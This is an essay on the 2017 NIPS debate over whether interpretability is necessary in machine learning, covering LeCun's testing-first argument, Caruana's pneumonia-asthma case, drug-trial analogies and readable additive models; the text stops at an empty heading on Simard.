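# The NIPS 2017 debate on whether interpretability is necessary in machine learning

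## The symposium, the speakers and the surviving record

On 7 December 2017, at the NIPS conference in Long Beach, California, a panel of researchers publicly debated whether machine learning needs interpretability. NIPS, short for Neural Information Processing Systems and since renamed NeurIPS, is the field's leading annual meeting. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model has learned or why it gives a particular output. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a professor at New York University, argued that interpretability is unnecessary because what matters is how a model performs in tests. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard, both of Microsoft, argued that it is necessary.

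By then companies wanted to use machine learning in medicine, finance and driving, where a mistake can hurt someone. Sam Greydanus (2017), who attended the conference and was working for the Explainable AI project of DARPA, the US defence research agency, wrote that people in those three areas need to trust an algorithm and will want explanations of its decisions. He put attendance at the symposium at more than 3,000 and felt that interpretability was a central issue that year. He was not a neutral observer, since it was his own research topic, but the attendance suggests that others also thought it was important.

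### The event and the sides

*Interpretable Machine Learning*, the proceedings of the symposium (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017), lists five organisers: Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana and William Herlands. Both of the people known to have spoken for interpretability were therefore organisers. Their call for papers nonetheless invited "perspectives either for or against interpretability in general", along with methods that are interpretable from the start, such as rule-based ones, and methods that give insight into existing models. Few contributors seem to have offered such perspectives. Judging by their titles, nearly all of the 25 papers in the proceedings present or apply a technique, on subjects including the retina and the Amazon catalogue, and only three or four ask what interpretability is or how to measure it.

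The organisers' abstract leaned towards interpretability too. On the conference's page for the symposium, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they wrote that for self-driving cars "straightforward black-box models will not suffice", because people need ways of understanding the cars' rare but costly mistakes. Their other example was a complex model that predicts crime. They suggested that its builder could study what the model had learned to find out what drives crime, which would help with public policy. The builder might also notice that the model relied on the geometry of crime clusters, and use that to design a better one. People who wrote about the debate afterwards focused mainly on the concern in the first example, whether anyone can safely rely on a model they cannot follow.

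The same page described two kinds of panel. One was to be a moderated debate, in which speakers would argue each side of topics the organisers had chosen beforehand, with questions after each argument. The other was an ordinary discussion moderated by Caruana, which NIPS listed as *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou* (2017). This panel also included Zachary Lipton, who had written the year before about how little agreement there was on what interpretability means. The organisers also launched a challenge on explainable machine learning that day.

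It is not certain who took part in the debate. The programme entry, NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists three names and misspells LeCun's. A statistician who blogged about the debate in the first days of January 2018 mentioned four participants. Two against two would be the natural arrangement, with the fourth speaker on LeCun's side, but the entry names neither a fourth speaker nor a moderator.

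The blogger gave the question as whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning, with LeCun on the negative side. If that is close to the wording on the day, the word "necessary" meant LeCun only had to show that people can manage without understanding a model, not that understanding it is worthless. Caruana and Simard had to point to something that goes wrong without that understanding and that careful testing would not have caught.

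### Tests and black boxes

The simplest model to picture is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories after training on examples whose category is already known. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 old loans and wants to predict which borrowers will default. It might train a classifier on 8,000 of them, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the outputs mostly match what the borrowers did. It would then run the finished model on the other 2,000 and count the errors. This is called a held-out test, and it helps detect whether the model has merely memorised its training examples.

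As Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, people usually split the data at random, so the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. The score is therefore a good guide to how the model will do on more loans like the old ones, but not to much else. New loans may differ because the economy changes or because borrowers respond to the model. In Lipton's example, an applicant asks for higher credit limits but spends the same amount as before. This lowers the ratio of debt to available credit and raises the applicant's credit rating, without making repayment any more likely. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the test cases and the cases a model is used on. Interpretability does not guarantee protection against it. FICO, the credit-scoring company in Lipton's example, chose a simple type of model partly because people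 can interpret it, but applicants still manipulate their ratings.

The bank can compute a test score from only the model's predictions and the right answers. LeCun's position depends on this test working for any classifier, including one that no human could read. Lipton, by contrast, argued that if people have seen the score and still ask for an interpretation, they must want something that the score leaves out. After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the demand arises where the formal objective, usually accuracy on the test set, does not capture what matters in real use. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but nobody knows how to express lawfulness as a quantity to maximise.

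A black-box model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The first kind mattered in this debate. In a February talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) counted neural networks, random forests and boosted trees as black boxes (the last two combine large numbers of decision trees). He said that the most accurate methods are often the least intelligible, and that using them in health care can be dangerous however accurate they are. He gave the talk almost ten months before the debate, to a different audience, so it is evidence of his views beforehand but not of what he said in the debate.

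### What "interpretable" can mean

People who call a model interpretable may mean different things. Lipton sorted the meanings into transparency, which is about how the model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which is about what else people can learn from a trained model, whether or not they understand how it works.

Lipton divided transparency into three kinds. The strictest, which he called simulatability, requires that a person be able to take in the whole model at once. In practice, this means the person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. Decomposability is looser and requires only that each part make sense by itself, as when one branch point of a decision tree stands for all patients whose diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can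 prove that training a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, will settle on a single solution, but Lipton wrote that researchers could not guarantee in advance that training a deep neural network would work on a new problem.

None of this corresponds neatly to the type of model. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton also warned that a model can mislead even when each of its parts is readable. For example, when a linear model predicts who will catch flu, the weight it puts on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people at most risk are also more likely to get the vaccine. Someone who looked only at a positive weight could conclude that the vaccine causes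 flu.

A post-hoc explanation is produced in a separate step after training. A program may generate a sentence justifying the output, highlight the parts of an image that most affected it (a saliency map), or show a doctor which earlier tumours the model treats as similar to the present one. Any of these can be useful without showing how the model works. The difference matters for the debate because the two kinds of interpretability address different concerns. A doctor who suspects that a model has learned something false about patients needs to see what it has learned, and a plausible sentence generated afterwards may not reveal it. A customer who wants to know why the bank refused a loan might be satisfied with a post-hoc explanation.

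### An earlier round in 2015

LeCun had put forward a version of his view two years earlier at Algorithms Among Us, a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society held at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Krakovna, who helped organise the symposium and was researching interpretability at the time, described his remarks in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). She reported that LeCun thought the main advantage of interpretability was greater robustness, meaning that a model keeps working when conditions change. He thought better transfer learning, the reuse of what a model has learned on one task for another, should bring that anyway, without making the model less effective. He added that models with a reputation for transparency, such as decision trees, do not always deserve it. Lipton wrote much the same the following year.

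Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that researchers need transparency to explain to the rest of the world what their systems are doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft said the participants needed a clearer definition before they could conclude anything.

Krakovna does not make clear whether Liang was answering LeCun directly, but Liang's point reveals the gap in LeCun's argument. Another route to robustness would make interpretability redundant if robustness were its only use, but no advance in transfer learning will let a patient or a court know what a system is doing. LeCun's argument in 2015 relied on transfer learning, which improves a model, whereas listeners in 2017 heard him rely on testing, which measures how good a model is. The 2017 claim is in one respect bolder, because a model may be fragile in ways that no one has thought to test.

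### The quarrel over "alchemy"

The debate took place in the same week as a louder argument about the state of the field. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, criticized the field in his speech accepting the conference's Test of Time award for work from a decade before. Synced (2017), an AI news site, reported the speech's best-remembered line, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Greydanus understood him to mean that researchers spend too much time improving performance on datasets and too little finding out why things go right or wrong. Rahimi said that machine learning systems now govern health care and influence elections, and that society ought to build them on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

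LeCun replied within a day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called Rahimi's charge insulting, but his main objection was that it was wrong. He wrote that understanding is good, but that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, citing the telescope and optics, the steam engine and thermodynamics, and the aeroplane and aerodynamics. He said theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only when their practical importance gives them a reason to. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because no theorem guaranteed that training would converge, even though the networks worked in practice. He compared keeping to methods with a good theory to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

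This dispute was separate from the one about interpretability, though the two are easy to confuse. Rahimi wanted to know why training methods work, which is closest to what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. Someone could have a complete theory of training and still be unable to read a single trained model, and a short list of rules is readable even if nobody can explain why the algorithm arrived at those particular rules. LeCun's post is in his own words, so it is better evidence of his thinking that week than any summary of the debate, but only on the question of why training methods work.

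LeCun's reasoning applies here, and his examples make a good case that inventions can work before anyone has a theory of them. The examples are less useful for judging whether people were safe in the meantime, and early steam boilers exploded fairly often. The defenders of interpretability were asking about that safety, at least in medicine.

Many attendees treated Rahimi's talk and the interpretability debate as one argument, though they were separate. In *My NIPS write up*, a data scientist who blogs as datapythonista reduced both to the question of whether it matters how well researchers understand their models or only how few errors the models make on new data. He admitted that this was a free interpretation. David Abel, a doctoral student whose conference notes appear in KDnuggets' *NIPS 2017 Key Points & Summary Notes* (2017), wrote that people discussed Rahimi's talk all week and that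 most of those he spoke to agreed with it. A few replied that deep learning worked too well for the criticism to have much force. Abel thought Rahimi was asking for rigour, including careful experiments, more than for theory. If so, LeCun's reply addressed only part of the complaint, because it treated the complaint as one about missing theory.

The debate continued after the conference. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton held a panel on it, *Deep Learning: Alchemy or Science?*, whose speakers included LeCun and Lipton. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* treats it as an argument that recurs whenever practice seems to be ahead of theory. Critics had already called AI alchemy in the 1960s, when it worked badly in practice as well. The article suggests that by the time of the later dispute, most people had made up their minds and there may have been nobody left to persuade.

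### What survives of the debate

NIPS's own entry for the debate consists of a title, with no video, slides or transcript. It is good evidence of who was due to speak, but it doesn't show what they said.

datapythonista linked to a recording on YouTube and remarked on how excited people were about the debate and the "celebrities" on the stage. A reader of the statistician's blog post linked to what he believed was a recording on Vimeo. A recording preserves the speakers' words and their order, so it is better evidence than any written account that contradicts it.

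Some people commented on the debate without having seen a recording. In early January the statistician believed that none existed, and relied on a Twitter thread in which someone with a verified account had summarised the debate. The statistician conceded that such a summary does not convey tone and may lose context. For example, the statistician took LeCun to be saying that researchers running drug trials try a drug and hope that not too many people die. An unnamed commenter, who seems to have heard the debate or a recording of it, objected that LeCun had also described trials as going in stages, including animal tests, and had mentioned that researchers stop a trial if too many patients die or if the drug is so successful that there is no reason to continue. The thread is therefore a fair guide to the subjects discussed, but a poor basis for judging how carefully the speakers made their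 points.

The same commenter left the fullest short account of the exchange between LeCun and Caruana. It is a few sentences written from memory and may not follow the order of the debate. According to the commenter, LeCun's main point was that testing is what matters in the end. Caruana's main point was that people can find some faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results, and he cited a model for pneumonia patients that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. LeCun conceded only that people have to be careful in how they test. That concession reads like a reply, so it probably came after the pneumonia case. LeCun also observed that before 1970 people took aspirin although no one knew how it worked. The commenter does not say when LeCun made this observation, and reports nothing from Simard or the fourth speaker.

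## The argument that testing is enough

LeCun's case, as the commenter on the statistician's blog remembered it, rests on a comparison with medicine. The commenter gives only fragments, but they fit together into an argument:

1. Doctors prescribe a drug because staged trials have shown that it works and is safe enough.
2. They often prescribe it without knowing how it works, as they did with aspirin before 1970.
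3. Researchers can test a machine learning model as well as they can test a drug.
4. So people can rely on a well-tested model without understanding how it works.

If the commenter remembers correctly, LeCun made the first two points and something close to the fourth. The third isn't in the comment, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, and it is by far the weakest of the three premises.

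The second premise is true, and aspirin is one of many examples. Doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Mayo (2022) quotes a 2021 Lancet article in which Ghassemi and colleagues make a similar point about acetaminophen (paracetamol). Experts offer competing explanations of how it works, but numerous randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective.

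Aspirin itself is an awkward example because people first trusted it after long use, not staged tests. It went on sale in 1899, about fifty years before randomised trials became common. It had also been in use for about eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children, around 1980. An explanation of the drug would probably not have helped, since pharmacologists had worked out its main mechanism about ten years earlier without suspecting the problem. Researchers found the link by comparing the medicines taken by children with and without the syndrome.

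Defenders of black-box models also compare them to machines. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Max Welling says he isn't too worried about understanding every part of a model if someone can certify it for its intended use. He boards aeroplanes, he says, without knowing how their software works. But he thinks models people can't follow will be unacceptable for some purposes, including decisions that affect people's lives. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines in the same way. These comparisons are weaker than the one with aspirin, because the engineers who wrote the aeroplane's software understand it and can look for faults in it, while nobody can do that with a black-box model of the complex kind.

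### The quarrel over deaths in trials

The first premise annoyed the statistician, who called it false and damaging and said that an introductory course in statistical design is enough to show why. The statistician knew LeCun's remark about deaths in drug trials only from the Twitter summary. After the commenter explained that LeCun had described staged testing and early stopping, someone, apparently the statistician, admitted later in the thread that relying on an extracted quotation was part of the problem. The same person added that handling deaths and side effects is central to both the design and the ethics of trials, and that predictive AI had shown little sign of either.

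The correction shows that LeCun knows how trials work, but it doesn't help his argument. A drug company normally tests a new drug on animals, then on a few volunteers to check for safety, then on a larger group of patients to find a dose, and finally on hundreds or thousands of patients in a randomised trial. It exposes more people only if the previous stage went well. LeCun's more careful description made this process look less like what machine learning researchers usually do, which is to score a finished model on stored data.

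Trials are worth the trouble because plausible ideas often turn out to be wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to protect against cancer. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early when this group developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group. The trial supports LeCun's argument because testing showed that an attractive explanation was wrong, and it also shows why trials need stopping rules.

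Another reader of the blog disagreed with the statistician, pointing out that approved drugs do kill people. If a tenth of the population takes a drug for forty years, the reader argued, no trial will detect every small effect that matters. Tests of models have the same limit, and simple arithmetic shows that it is severe.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of cases, and testers try it on n cases drawn independently at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.3% and n is 1,000, this is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, and it would be lower at any higher failure rate. So after 1,000 cases without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, because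 solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3.

A failure rate of up to 0.3% may be good enough for recommending films, but a hospital network that used the model on a million patients could see nearly 3,000 failures, which would still be consistent with the test result. To lower that limit to one in a million, testers would need three million cases without a failure.

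The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of patient, who makes up one in 500 of the population, and never fails on anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 0.2%, which is under the ceiling. A random sample of 1,000 patients will include two of this kind on average, but about 13% of such samples will include none, and the model will then pass with a perfect score. If a specialist clinic buys the model and one in ten of its patients are of this kind, the model will fail on 10% of the clinic's patients, more than thirty times the ceiling, even though the testers' arithmetic was correct.

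Testers can also spoil the calculation by looking at the results too often. If a team tries 50 different models, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, it should expect two or three of them to get through 1,000 cases without a failure by luck. If it reports only those, the 95% figure is no longer valid. Kyunghyun Cho, another researcher Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, sees a similar problem in research on distribution shift. Researchers build a benchmark to represent the changed conditions and then improve their methods against it, so they already know something about conditions they are supposed to know nothing about. Cho says this nullifies many of the findings. He wants researchers to specify the kind of shift first and settle on a method before running it on any benchmark.

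Sometimes people have no suitable sample to test a model on. Shen, who defends black-box testing more explicitly than almost anyone, says that if people have plenty of examples of the cases they care about and have defined success, they can estimate the model's performance directly from data kept out of training. Otherwise, they have to infer it from other evidence, such as the model's results on different kinds of data or mathematical proofs about how a model of that design must behave. Shen calls all such evidence "behavior certificates" and thinks researchers should produce more of it instead of opening up black boxes.

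Shen mainly claims that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, while interpretability is neither. That may be right in principle, because the right input would reveal anything a model does, but a tester has limited time and has to choose which inputs to try. Shen concedes that interpretability is useful, though not necessary. It can greatly reduce the amount of data people need, and it can help when they haven't fully specified what they want from the model, which is probably the case in most hospitals.

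Random sampling is also a poor guide when somebody is trying to make the model fail. A failure that occurs once in a million random cases may occur every time for an attacker who knows how to produce it. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) considers what to do if your livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. Potts works on interpretability but would rely first on behavioural tests, with large and varied teams of people and AI systems looking for weaknesses. Potts expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the uses become more adversarial, and would therefore invest in interpretability over the long term.

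### Trials and held-out tests

The third premise treats testing a model and testing a drug as the same sort of activity. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to receive the drug or not. The two groups then tend to be similar in age, health and wealth, and in ways nobody has thought to measure. If one group does better by more than luck would explain, the drug is the reason. Without random assignment, researchers risk confounding, in which a third factor produces a misleading association. For example, a drug that doctors reserve for their sickest patients can look deadly even if it saves lives.

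A held-out test involves no assignment. Nobody acts on the model's predictions about old cases, so the test can't show what would happen if somebody did. It also takes the treatment that past patients received as given. The pneumonia model that Caruana cited in the debate had this kind of fault.

Confounding can also affect comparisons between models and people. Mayo imagines someone asking whether you would rather be operated on by a machine with a 90% success rate or a doctor with an 80% success rate. The answer depends partly on where the numbers come from, since the doctor may have had the hardest cases. A held-out test can avoid this problem by giving both the same cases, but it still relies on an assumption. Mayo quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who championed this style of modelling in 2001 and wrote that its theory's one assumption is that the data are independent draws from a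 single unknown distribution. The econometrician Aris Spanos complains that modellers don't test this assumption, and a random split of old records, like the bank's, can't test it.

The drug analogy therefore supports running trials of models much more than it supports relying on held-out tests. A group of hospitals could randomly assign patients to doctors who see the model's advice or to doctors who don't, and then count deaths. If fewer patients died in the first group, the hospitals would have good evidence that using the model saves lives, even if nobody knew how it worked. LeCun's argument is strong when the testing consists of trials like this.

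A trial result is less durable for a model than for a drug. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and human bodies don't vary much from one city to the next, but a model for patients depends on records, which hospitals keep differently. If a clinic starts ordering a blood test for everyone instead of only for patients who look ill, having had the test no longer suggests that a patient looked ill. Drug trials have a version of this problem, because trial patients are often healthier or younger than the people who later take the drug, but a change in a hospital's software can stop a model from working and has no effect on whether a drug works.

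Trials are also slow and expensive, and a trial of a bad model harms patients. It would be better to find the fault before the trial, and reading the model is one way to look for it, much as animal tests weed out some dangerous drugs. Mayo, who takes no side between explaining models and testing them, supports trials where they are feasible but notes how restricted their use is. Mayo would also like more use of statistical models whose assumptions people can check.

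Mayo also gives an example that suggests a readable model is not enough. Researchers at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would suit a breast cancer patient, and doctors were using it on patients before anyone had properly validated it. The researchers had left out data that didn't fit, and it took years to sort out the errors in the code. Mayo doubts that the model was a black box in the AI sense. Proper validation would have exposed its problems whether or not anyone could understand how it worked.

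### London's defence of opaque medical AI

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, name the philosopher Alex John London among those who think opaque medical AI poses no special problem. London set out this position in 2019 and gives the fullest philosophical defence of putting testing first.

London begins by asking why anyone expects experts to explain themselves. The expectation goes back to the ancient Greeks and suits a field such as structural engineering. Engineers know nearly everything relevant about why a bridge stays up, so they can justify each decision by pointing to causes and use the same knowledge to improve the bridge. Doctors, by contrast, know only some of the causes of most diseases, and their theories about the rest are often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage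 of trials fail there, although researchers had a reason to think each would work.

Acting on such theories has hurt people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, the removal of the whole breast and surrounding tissue, because they believed taking out as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Doctors also gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, based on another theory that failed when researchers tested it. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful measurement deserves more trust than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because if a hospital picks a less accurate model for its simplicity, some patients will go undiagnosed.

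London adds that interpretability can mislead. A doctor who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and try to act on them. Suppose a model treats a negative cocaine test as a sign that a patient is likely to return to hospital. The doctor can't learn from this what the negative test indicates or how to keep the patient well. People may also be tempted to use a readable model for jobs that nobody has tested it on.

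Erasmus and colleagues find a related oddity in the case for explanation. If more accurate systems are harder to explain, and people need an explanation to judge whether to trust a system, then they can't judge whether to trust the most accurate ones. This seems backwards, since accuracy should count in a system's favour.

London's medical history is a good reply to people who want models to justify their predictions with medical theory, but it works less well against people who want to check a model for mistakes. The surgeons were wrong about how cancer spreads, which is a reason to distrust explanations of disease. Reading a model is a different activity. Someone who reads a short list of rules can see, without guessing about biology, that it sends asthma patients home. The reader then knows to ask whether that rule is a bad one, though this is a medical question and the reader may get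 it wrong.

London also asks for far more testing than a score on held-out data. Regulators should approve a model for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, and discourage other uses. Developers should test it on several data sets from different settings to find out where it stops working. Before doctors adopt it, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that follow new patients and measure outcomes that matter to them, and someone should keep checking it afterwards. In a 2021 Science article that Mayo quotes, Babic and colleagues likewise want regulators to put less weight on explanations and more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices.

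The best reply to London came from a group of philosophers who argued that preferring accuracy to interpretability may itself be a lethal prejudice. They said London too readily assumes that a more accurate model will make patients healthier. A model helps only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a model they can't follow even when it is right. A less accurate model that they understand could therefore save more lives, because doctors would act on its good advice and notice some of its bad advice. The philosophers did not want to ban black-box models, but they denied that accuracy should always take priority.

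This is a serious objection to using accuracy as the measure of success, but a weaker one to testing. Researchers can find out whether doctors do better with a readable model or a more accurate opaque one by randomly assigning doctors to one or the other and comparing how their patients fare. The trials London asked for, which measure outcomes in patients, could include this comparison. A later article, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, argues that even an approximate explanation of a model's reasoning can make a doctor and a model more accurate as a team. Researchers could test that claim in the same way.

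How much a doctor is involved probably matters too. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box systems, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

### LeCun's restatement in 2023

LeCun returned to the subject on 18 December 2023, in a live discussion with the cardiologist Eric Topol hosted by Nabla, a health-care AI company. According to *AI in Healthcare*, Cassan's summary on Nabla's website, LeCun again compared AI to treatments whose mechanisms nobody knows. He said that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is", more than explainability. He also repeated a comparison with trusting a taxi driver, which belongs to a separate argument about human decisions.

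LeCun's mention of clinical trials commits him to the kind of testing that the drug analogy supports. Topol largely agreed. He thought researchers might want to look further into how models work as AI progresses, but that the overriding goal was for a model to be accurate and to benefit patients. He also thought studies should compare AI alone with AI and a physician together, instead of comparing machines with clinicians. But he complained that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a great many medical algorithms without solid evidence, and he called for rigorous studies in diverse populations. The regulator was already letting hospitals use models without the kind of testing LeCun was relying on.

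## The argument that tests miss what a model has learned

As the commenter on the statistician's blog remembered it, Caruana told LeCun that some faults in testing show up only if people can interpret the results. His evidence was a medical project from the 1990s in which a model did well in its tests but could have killed patients. Many in the audience probably already knew the case, which Been Kim of Google Brain had used near the start of a tutorial on interpretability at another machine learning conference that summer.

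### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost over $3 billion, and patients with a mild case are usually more comfortable at home. The researchers planned to have a model predict each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and send the others home.

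Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight ways of building such a model. They had the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352. As their main measure, they counted the deaths among the patients each model rated most likely to survive. Among the roughly 30% of patients each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died.

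Caruana, a co-author who had worked on the neural network, returned to the project almost twenty years later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written with Lou and other colleagues. The paper reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, by a wide margin on one set of pneumonia data. On that data, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input a single weight. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. The team still decided that the network was too dangerous to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

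A rule about asthma changed their minds. Some of the team were working on a program that learns if-then rules, which Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe. One rule, for example, put patients under 23 at low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. Caruana recalled in his February 2017 talk that the program also learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team asked the doctors about this, they said they considered asthma a serious danger for pneumonia patients but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

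Treatment confounded the link between asthma and risk, because pneumonia patients with asthma received aggressive treatment. The team assumed that the neural network had learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew of ways to fix this, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

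Nearly all of this story comes from Caruana and his later co-authors. Ambrosino and colleagues don't mention the asthma rule in their paper. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), by Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, Caruana and other members of the original team still stressed the importance of finding the model with the best possible predictions. The story may well be true, since researchers can pursue predictive accuracy in a journal and still be cautious in a clinic. But Caruana and colleagues inferred what the network had learned from what the rule program had learned, and they report no direct check of the network.

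### Why the held-out test confirms the error

In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals has treated 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom had asthma. Every asthma patient received intensive care, and 5% of them died, but 20% would have died without it. Among the other 9,000 patients, 10% died.

The hospitals train a model on 7,000 of these records and hold back 3,000. The model learns that asthma patients have a 5% risk of death. About 15 of the roughly 300 asthma patients in the held-back records died, so the test confirms the prediction. More records from the same hospitals would only confirm it more precisely.

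The hospitals then start sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. The next 1,000 asthma patients go home and 200 die, compared with 50 under the old practice. Using the model has caused 150 additional deaths, and its prediction has become wrong only because doctors acted on it.

No asthma patient in the records was treated at home, so neither the training cases nor the test cases could show how often such patients die there.

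Caruana pointed out in his talk that the model is right for some purposes. An insurance company deciding how much money to set aside should use the lower risk for asthma patients, because their doctors will go on treating them aggressively. The model is dangerous for a hospital to use, even though its test score is the same.

He also warned that deleting the asthma column from the data doesn't solve the problem. The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, for example, so a model could still partly infer who has asthma. He advised keeping variables like asthma in the data and using a model that people can read and edit.

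### Reading and editing an additive model

The model that Caruana and colleagues recommended in 2015 is a generalized additive model with some pairs of inputs added:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p. The function g converts p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which risks can be added. β₀ is everyone's starting score. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for two inputs together, and people can view it as a heat map. An ordinary generalized additive model has no fᵢⱼ terms.

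In the pneumonia model, an average patient has a risk of 10%, which corresponds to a score of about −2.2. If everything else is average, being under 50 lowers the score by about 0.27, giving a risk of about 8%, and being 86 raises it by about 0.35, giving a risk of about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, which would raise an average patient's risk to about 23% or more. A doctor can work out the effect of every input this way and see exactly how the model arrived at its prediction.

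To train the model, a program first fits the single curves using many small decision trees. It then searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The researchers kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data, which made 56 graphs in all. In the graph for age and cancer, the added risk from cancer is highest in the youngest patients, perhaps because cancers that begin in childhood differ from those that begin later. The researchers also repeated the training 100 times on resampled data to see how much each curve varied.

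The graph for asthma immediately showed the old problem, that the model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues suggest either setting the curve to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Removing a curve does not bias the predictions as a whole, because the program centres each curve so that its average effect across the training patients is zero.

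Editing the model is easier than deciding what the corrected risk should be. In the invented example, setting the asthma curve to zero would give asthma patients roughly the average risk, 9.5%, but their risk at home is 20%. The 20% figure can't be inferred from the records, so it would have to come from doctors' judgement or other data. The corrected model would also do worse on the held-out test, because only 5% of the asthma patients in the test died. A team that chose between the two versions by test score would therefore choose the uncorrected one.

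Caruana and colleagues compared the additive models with other methods on two tasks, using AUC as the score. For pneumonia, they used the same 14,199 patients and train-test split as the 1997 study. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 from the following year for testing, and 3,956 features per patient.

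| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Generalized additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Generalized additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

On these two tasks, the researchers lost almost no accuracy by using a model they could read. They did not retrain a neural network for the comparison, but they say the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put those networks about level with the best additive model.

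The additive model also revealed two suspicious patterns that the 1990s team had missed. In its curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lower the risk of dying. (In the 2017 talk, Caruana named chest pain and heart disease.) The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got more care and got it earlier, though they hadn't yet confirmed this. The rule program had learned neither pattern, so a team that used its rules to find the network's faults would have corrected the asthma pattern and missed the other two. In a later talk, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, Caruana described a more direct method called distillation, which trains a readable model to imitate the black-box one.

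### Simard and machine teaching

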